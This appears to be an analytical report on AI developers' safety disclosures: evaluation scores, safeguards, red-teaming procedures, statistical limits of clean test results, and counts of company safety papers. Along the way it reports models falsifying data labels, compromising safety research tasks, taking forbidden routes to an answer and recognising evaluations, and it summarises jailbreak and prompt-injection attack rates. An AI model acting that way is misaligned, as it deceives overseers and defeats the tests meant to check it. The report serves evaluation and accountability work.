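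Some developers now sell the same model with and without certain safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Readers would learn little from a biology score for "the model" unless Anthropic specified which form it had tested.

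### Strong scores and claims of low risk

Even a reader who knows how a test worked may not see how the developer drew its conclusion from the score. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic claimed their models lacked dangerous capabilities but published scores that seemed to indicate the opposite.

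OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. It published four biology tests of o3. The model scored so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded from these results that o3 could not yet give such help. Google DeepMind relied on six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its level of concern. It gave thresholds for many tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion.

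Stein-Perlman also argues that weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. On part of a test of AI research skills, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. Google DeepMind raised one of its scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts, which may be closer to real use, since people can often try again. When other researchers reran one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman acknowledges picking striking examples, so they show that an error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion but not how large the typical error is.

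The critique faults the companies for leaving out the argument that connects the scores to the risk. It does not establish that any of these models was dangerous. A model can beat virologists on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, and Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to fit its claim. Reed and colleagues, who also found this argument missing, point out that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of binding themselves to a formula. They suggest that a developer could still publish in advance an example of the results that would make it raise its estimate of the risk, and revise the example later if necessary.

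### When safety came to depend on safeguards

During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This resolved much of Stein-Perlman's complaint about biology, because the companies no longer had to argue that high scores did not show dangerous capabilities. They now had to show that ordinary users could not use those capabilities and that criminals could not steal the weights.

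To check those claims, readers need to know which requests the safeguards cover, whether the safeguards are always on, how hard people have tried to get past them, and which kinds of thief the company's security could stop. Even a precise benchmark score doesn't provide this information, and STREAM is of limited help because it was written for benchmarks.

The first disclosures were uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic outlined their safeguards, which relied heavily on classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), and published evidence of how well the safeguards resisted attack. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards, not even that it used classifiers. xAI said it had "filters" for biological and chemical weapons but did not explain how they worked. On security, OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risks but did not specify which attackers it had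 in mind.

The Astra card has far more on safeguards, including a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. But this is a public summary of the full internal report that informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's decision to release the model. Readers therefore see only part of what the decision-makers saw about safeguards, though they can at least see the biology test scores and thresholds behind the company's classification.

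### How many published claims stand up

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often readers can verify what developers publish. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. It rated 38.1% as well supported, 20.1% as unsupported and about 42% as in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

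The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard benchmarks on many companies' models. Neither source is much like a frontier developer's system card, because many Hugging Face cards come from small teams and HELM's reports come from outside evaluators. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the main figure, but it reflects only chance variation within the sample and doesn't indicate how OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims would fare.

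Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, a sample closer to the frontier. It also applied a stricter test, which was whether someone could validate a claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims, or 21%, passed. With so few claims, the true share could easily be 15% or 30%, but it is unlikely to be near half. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the method and lack of access to whatever the developer had used. Developers could fix the first two by writing more clearly and completely, without releasing anything sensitive, but lack of access is harder to fix.

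### Results that outsiders cannot rerun

Readers may understand a test but be unable to repeat it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, others on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that the public service did not offer. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some of the details on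 contamination that it used to give.

Two other circumstances made checking harder. Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user, so an outsider who got a lower score might not know whether the safeguard had caused it or the published figure was wrong. When Simula published its analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could run either model, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

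Simula's strongest criticism is that Anthropic's card puts unfavorable results beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Because the card includes these results, readers can check the headline against them, but they have to read well past the headline to find them.

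*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, describes a similar problem with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British organisations published independent evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety, because key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and the capability tests relied heavily on internal methods.

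The same problem affects routine benchmark scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked for the few settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with reports from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

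The zero may overstate how secretive developers are. The corpus draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so it might omit a setting mentioned deep in a PDF. That limitation less easily explains why only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, 94 showed a disagreement above the researchers' 5% threshold. Different settings could account for much of that disagreement, but nobody can tell without knowing what the settings were.

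### What developers can publish about hazardous tests

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A detailed biological test, with model answers, could serve as a guide to the hardest steps in making a weapon. Publishing a test can also spoil it for later models. SecureBio therefore adds to its tests "canary strings", distinctive text that helps reveal whether the material has leaked. For most of its private tests, it withholds the solutions even from the companies whose models it examines and gives them only overall scores so that they can't train a model to do well on particular questions.

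In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes sorting information by who should see it. High-level findings, results on public benchmarks and a study's limitations would be public. Fully specified threat models and in-depth methods would go to trusted networks, while private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses would stay private. Some items could move between tiers depending on the results. The scheme protects dangerous details, but it could also justify withholding much of what STREAM asks developers to publish, because "in-depth evaluation methods" might cover the number of attempts the model had at each question as well as a recipe for growing a pathogen.

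STREAM handles the conflict item by item. A developer can print a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example about modifying a pathogen. It hides the organism, the trait and the genes, but readers can still see that the answer needs genetic targets, step-by-step procedures, safety measures and a way to verify the result. A note adds that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test, so readers can judge how demanding the test is.

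If even a redacted version would be too risky, the developer can show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Under STREAM, the item then counts as reported. Readers have to trust the independent body instead of checking the material, so the statement is more useful if it specifies what the body saw and how long it had to review it.

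Developers could publish much of what is missing from system cards without such an arrangement. For the Astra virology test, OpenAI could have said in a sentence or two which snapshot it tested, how many runs it did and whether the model had web access. These details seem unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

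## What is published about red teaming

Red-team findings depend heavily on the team, so readers need to know who the testers were, what they could access and how long they had. The STREAM standard doesn't fully cover red teaming, but OpenAI has published an account of its own procedure.

### OpenAI's procedure

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside testers, which it has done since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

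The first step is choosing testers for the areas OpenAI wants to prioritize. Its staff set the initial priorities because they have seen early test results and know where the model is likely to have improved. Ideally, they pair each area with a hypothesis about who might be harmed, and by whom or what. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Testers can add areas that the staff did not think of.

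OpenAI then decides which version of the model to give the red teamers. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal new dangers, but that version is harder to use, and the findings may be out of date by release. A nearly finished version is closer to the released product but may lack its monitoring and enforcement. Only the released product has every protection, but the public is already using it by the time red teamers test it.

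The instructions for testers describe the model, its known limits, any existing safeguards and the risks of most interest. Testers looking for unknown risks can choose what to try, while others get a specific threat to work on and a set format for reporting their findings. The interface also affects what they find. Testers can automate their attempts through an API, or use the ordinary chat window to see what a customer would see.

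Testers usually record their findings in a standard format: the prompt and response, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then check each finding against company policy. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

OpenAI turns some red-teaming findings into tests that it can easily run again. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused or adequately rewritten the prompts that broke the rules. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI built a safeguard and a test that detects any departure from the preset voices.

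### What the system cards include

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions testers used in a red-teaming exercise and when, the areas they covered, their backgrounds, and examples of findings that influenced decisions. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports something about every step of its procedure, but much more about some steps than others.

| Step | What OpenAI reports for Astra |
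|---|---|
| Choosing testers | The names of several outside organisations, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Gray Swan, but not of the four firms that searched for jailbreaks |
| Giving access | Apollo had a near-final version for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. SecureBio had versions with and without safeguards. |
| Instructions | What counted as a serious attack in the jailbreak search |
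| Recording findings | Summaries, some with counts and examples |
| Making repeatable tests | A fixed set of attack prompts, checks against old jailbreaks, and automated attackers that adapt over several turns |

The repeatable tests are described in the most detail. Half the prompts in the fixed set come from an attacker program that OpenAI did not use in training, so a good score can't come only from recognising one program's style. In tests where the attacker adapts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. Gray Swan also tried 1,810 known attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a separate set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

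People wrote the seed prompts in OpenAI's 2024 account, while software wrote the attacks in Astra's fixed set. Automated tests are easier to describe in a card, and the human work is less visible to readers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that many red-team campaigns are private and produce only short summaries with little about method. Some of Meta's internal red-team figures have become public in court. Vaccaro and colleagues add that developers rarely report what the same testers could have done with an ordinary search engine, so readers can't tell how much the model added.

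Anthropic gives some of this human detail in its card for Mythos 5.1. The card lists the three chemists' ratings separately, which shows a sharp disagreement that an average would have hidden.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared companies more systematically in *Audit Cards*, scoring 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on whether each gave the context needed to interpret its results. Some of the reports were by developers and others by outside evaluators. A report got 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks by explaining that nobody had reviewed the work and why.

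Twelve of the 20 reports described the testers' expertise, but only three gave their backgrounds, such as their record of similar work. Seven specified the testers' access or resources, none of them thoroughly. Only three included any information on how testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and this mostly concerned the people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the evaluators. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection, conflicts and contracts.

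The table shows the scores for one document from each of the three main developers.

| Document | Who the testers were | Access and resources | Selection, conflicts and contracts | Average over all nine topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 card | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 card | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 paper | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |

Google's paper had the highest average of all 20 reports, but its card for Gemma 2, a smaller model, averaged only 0.56. These documents date from 2024. The Astra card contains more information about access than OpenAI's older cards.

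Outside testers can have conflicts of interest because they depend on access from developers, who generally have no legal duty to grant it. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get to test its next model. Testers may also have their own research or business interests, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can give testers an unfair advantage.

### Three levels of access

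"External testing" can mean anything from a few days of access to a chat window to a month of access to the model's inner workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access so that a developer can say briefly which kind of testing it means.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | When it might be suitable |
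|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | A minimum, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on their own material | A substantial amount, such as how the company ran its own tests | A significant jump in ability |
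| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Nearly everything relevant, including full internal test reports and red-team transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

More access mainly makes testers less likely to miss an ability, since further training can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. Under this scheme, reading a model's reasoning and testing a version without refusals both still count as black-box access. The access OpenAI describes for Apollo and SecureBio is therefore black-box, even though it goes well beyond what customers get.

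The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run the tools they already have, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Companies have some reason to limit evaluators' access and testing time. Evaluators could use detailed output to work out a model's size and design, and a leak about weak safeguards would help attackers. Longer testing also takes staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the findings no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting accounts and using confidentiality agreements. Their case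 is strongest on security, since other industries already let auditors see sensitive material this way. It is weaker on delay, which a company racing to release a model may not accept voluntarily.

### Pressures inside organisations

Even a complete description of the testers' access would not show whether their managers wanted them to succeed. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They included five red teamers inside organisations, three engineers who also did red teaming, one product manager, two people at outsourcing firms, five university researchers and one outside expert on risk. More than half had less than a year's experience.

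They disagreed about what red teaming was. The two people from outsourcing firms described it as acting as a malicious hacker to find technical flaws. People at technology companies were more likely to describe it as judging how a system and its users respond, and others compared it to content moderation. Many also did the work of a "blue team", which defends the system, and proposed fixes for the faults they found. The word "red-teamed" in a system card could refer to any of these activities.

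Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the term "red teaming" has narrowed. Military red teams challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone acted on it. An AI red team in that tradition might ask whether a company should build the product at all, but most AI red teams now look for faults in existing models.

Ren and colleagues found that late testing put pressure on the testers. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after engineers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a missed deadline. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. Another described a red team that interrupted the core functions of a weather-prediction product. Managers were furious and ordered the team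 to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

Other pressures were less dramatic. One expert testing a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, trying to get the system to repeat them. Such a list helps with compliance but draws attention away from harms that aren't on it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on safety, which was enough to avoid regulators' attention. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Most organisations offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output, although Ahmad and colleagues recommend it.

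A company is unlikely to report any of this in a system card. If managers stop a test early, the company can truthfully list the attacks the team tried without mentioning that the test was cut short.

The interviews are good evidence that such pressures exist, but they don't show whether the pressures occur at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or how common they are at the largest companies, which have more money for testing but also have release dates to meet. Ren and colleagues recruited all their participants in China through professional networks and personal referrals, and they don't identify any of them as working for a frontier developer. Many participants tested applications for shopping, fashion, education or therapy.

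### What "no failures found" is worth

When a developer reports that testers never succeeded in making a model misbehave, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the number of tries. If the model fails at a rate of *p* per try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*.

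| Independent tries with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 1% | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero | 5% |

After 30 attempts without a failure, a model could still fail one time in ten. After 300, it could still fail one time in a hundred, or 10,000 times in a million similar requests. If a model card omits the number of attempts, readers cannot tell these cases apart.

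A small test can easily miss a real fault. When Apollo tested Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 300 runs, Apollo would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. A clean result can therefore be good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare, catastrophic ones.

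The formula also assumes that tries are independent, and in real tests they often aren't. If 300 prompts consist of 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and the model always responds the same way to all ten wordings, the test contains only 30 independent tries, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Most cases are less extreme, but developers rarely publish enough detail to calculate how much the bound changes. Kaur cites Anthropic's card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

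A skilled human tester breaks the assumption more thoroughly. Each attempt depends on how the model responded to the previous one, so the chance of success changes as the tester learns. The tester may get steadily closer to making the model fail, or spend a week on one unpromising idea. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains hundreds of attempts. A second trial would need a different tester who knows nothing of the first one's work.

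By that count, the four firms that found no serious jailbreak in Astra may amount to four trials. If they worked independently and were equally skilled, the 95% upper bound on a fifth firm's chance of finding one is 53%. Counting each prompt as a separate trial would give a much lower but misleading bound.

Human testing can still provide strong evidence if the testers are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that a benchmark testing for a 0.1% failure rate would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But a team's high success rate on other models is not enough to show that its failure is strong evidence. If the team would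 also break the acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure only cuts the probability to 40%.

To estimate these rates, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. If the testers can't find the fault in that model, their failure to find it in the new model is not evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how well their testers do against them.

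Comparison with an older model can serve a similar purpose. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden route to an answer. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of cases. Astra's result is more informative because the same test so often elicited the behavior in the older model. OpenAI warns that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use, since the test involved only two planted services in unusually difficult problems.

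Even a very large number of clean runs may not show how a model behaves outside the test. When Apollo told Astra how inaccurate data would cause harm, the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the falsification rate would be about 0.015%. But in Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and Apollo's limited testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The upper bound applies outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there, which can't be checked by adding more runs.

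In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. None of the disclosures gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur proposes that developers publish those numbers for each type of harm, along with what they counted as one trial, the upper bound on the harm rate and the testers' success rate against a positive control. Measuring the success rate may take extra work, but a developer that has run the test already has the counts.

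## What developers' research papers show and leave out

Several researchers have counted frontier developers' research papers to work out which risks the companies study and which they neglect. The counts give a fair picture of what companies choose to publish but are much weaker evidence of what companies test, partly because the counts leave out system cards.

### How papers become data

Anyone who counts company papers has to find them, decide which belong to the company and which are about safety, sort them by topic and check the labels. Choices at each step can change the results.

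A search for developers' publications can miss some of them and produce a misleading result. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, drew on 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model judged from the titles alone whether each item was about safety. The share of Anthropic's work that was about safety appeared to fall steadily, but a reader pointed out that the search had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts much of its safety writing. The missing items included Anthropic's account of the 2025 exercise in which it and OpenAI tested each other's models.

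How papers are credited to developers matters just as much. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a larger LessWrong analysis, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers as safety research. Of these, 42 count as Google DeepMind papers if its researchers must have led the work, and 107 if one DeepMind author is enough.

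"Safety" can also be defined narrowly or broadly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, such as those about fairness, and 609 used both. A researcher who treats ethics as part of safety will therefore count nearly twice as many papers as one who doesn't.

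The definition of safety research can even change the trend. *Brainrot* (2026), which used a keyword search, found that safety's share of papers at AI conferences grew by about a third, from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. In the larger LessWrong analysis, the share grew sixfold over the same years, from 1% to 6%. The two cover different sets of papers, but the difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap.

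The last step is to find out how often the labels are wrong, usually by having people label a random sample without seeing the existing labels and then comparing the two. The sample should include papers the filter rejected, since checking only the ones it kept can't reveal what it missed. Most of these counts are published with no report of such a check.

### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), the first detailed map of company safety research, is now mainly of historical interest. It covers technical papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It excludes work on reducing the risks of systems already in use.

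The researchers searched the companies' websites by hand and used software to search a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They read the titles and abstracts, assigned each paper to the one category that fit best, and changed some of their choices after checking them with a language model.

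| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when the output is hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
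| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models seek power, and prevent it | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deception or other bad conduct, and try remedies on them | 1 | 1% |
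| Multi-agent safety | Reduce the risks when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims | 0 | 0% |

The study found only nine papers in 31 months about testing for dangerous capabilities. It excluded research that companies shared in other forms, such as the model cards with safety results that Anthropic published for Claude 2 and Claude 3 during the same period.

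Delaney and colleagues say their method also misses unpublished research, which they call a potentially significant limitation. To compensate, they considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design had few or no papers and weak incentives, so progress might be slow without outside funding. The weak incentives and lack of papers make it more plausible that the companies were doing little in those areas, but this is an inference from motive, and the researchers could not see the companies' internal work.

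The zero counts also depend on how the categories are defined. DeepMind had published papers on how AI agents interact, but Delaney and colleagues found none specifically about making those interactions safe.

The collection had gaps. A coding error excluded some papers from the first version, and the researchers corrected the error in September 2024. In the comments on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a forum post about the study, a reader who knew DeepMind's interpretability work said the data file missed about half of it. The researchers replied that most of the papers the reader listed had no matching keyword in the title and no link from the company's website. They chose not to add them because doing so would have treated the companies inconsistently. They did count Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called it a paper. Differences between companies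 may therefore partly reflect how each one labels and lists its work.

The same reader noticed two papers wrongly labelled as interpretability. A language model had assigned those provisional labels, and the researchers had already changed both. Human review evidently caught some mistakes, but the study gives no overall error rate. A single mistake matters a great deal in the smallest categories. The model organisms category, for example, has only one paper, so moving it would leave the category empty.

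### A broader count of companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Their definition is much broader than Delaney and colleagues' and includes bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products in use.

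The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts, but not system cards, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do the same for Meta. Each institution got credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

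A paper passed the first filter if its title or abstract contained any of 23 terms, among them "safety", "bias", "testing" and "control". About half of the papers passed. A language model then classified which of those were about safety and reliability, and sorted each of these into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

The companies' research concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation, both of which mostly concern models before release. The companies gave little attention throughout to policy and the risks of products in use. Their papers were also influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

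Some of the concentration on work before release comes from how the categories are defined. One of the eight, "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", includes deception, which can also happen after release. Several papers on persuasion and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, ended up in that category or others rather than in the post-deployment one, whose definition mentions both. Two language models classified only about 15% to 35% of the papers on testing and evaluation as dealing substantively with systems in use, though they left many papers unclassified. The split was about the same for companies and universities, so the neglect of deployed systems, at least in research on testing, isn't peculiar to industry.

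The study found that only 4% of company papers covered high-risk uses and problems of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations, compared with 6% of university papers. After adjustment for authorship, the company figure is 67 papers out of 1,527. That total covers all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are unrelated to safety, so the 4% is not a share of safety research.

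It also comes from a separate keyword search. The search for medical papers used only "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a paper about diagnosing patients that contained none of those terms. Google accounts for 63% of the company papers in the sample, while Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 8%, so either of those two could have a very different record without changing the total much.

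Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. That would fit press reports that DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons. But Microsoft and three of the universities also had notable declines, which competition between AI companies doesn't obviously explain. A delay in adding recent papers to the database could lower everyone's figures. The figures also cover generative AI research in general, and the trend for safety papers may have been different.

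The labels are the weakest part of the study. The researchers don't report having people check them, and they name three different OpenAI models as the classifier: o3-mini in the main text, 4o-mini under a chart and o4-mini in part of the appendix. Broad patterns, such as the large share of alignment and testing, would probably hold despite a moderate number of errors, but the total might not. If 3% of the 8,261 papers the filters discarded were about safety, the study missed about 250 papers, a fifth as many as it found.

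A single missing paper can also change the citation totals substantially. The researchers noticed that one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seemed to be missing. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total in the study from 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

A peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), has since appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*. It covers the same 1,178 papers, so it adds no evidence from after March 2025.

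### Newer counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists research up to the end of May 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff continued it. They included research that might plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and left out papers on hallucinations, research focused on capabilities, and model cards.

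| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| All three | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 | 114 |

Meta had nine papers and Alibaba Cloud four. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai had none.

On this list, the three leading companies' combined output of safety papers rose from 2023 to 2025, although Google DeepMind's fell. Anthropic's nearly tripled, but in the LessWrong analysis that overlooked its second website, the company's share of safety work shrank. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since a number can rise while a share falls, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of Anthropic from a reader who saw only the other.

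Safety's share of a company's published research is a poor guide to the company's priorities. As a reader of *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* argued, companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If a company keeps that work secret and publishes its safety research, safety will look like a larger part of its effort than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which makes safety's share look smaller.

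The larger LessWrong analysis gives the best recent breakdown by topic, though most of the papers it covers come from outside the big companies. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the largest topic, followed by 457 on alignment training. Another 286 are on red teaming and 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities, but only nine are on control, one of the two areas in which Delaney and colleagues found nothing. The analysis leaves out blog posts, workshop papers and preprints that never reached one of the three conferences, and its authors acknowledge that much safety research appears in those forms. They published the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can check it for mistakes, but they give no error rate for the safety labels.

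### Whether few papers mean little work

xAI has no papers on the institute's list, yet its model card for Grok 4 includes safety results.

Papers are a poor guide to release testing because a paper has to contain something new, while a release test is most useful when the developer repeats it unchanged. Only then can the developer compare results between models. A developer might publish a paper when it invents a test, then run the test on ten models without writing another paper. The later results may appear in system cards or may not be published at all.

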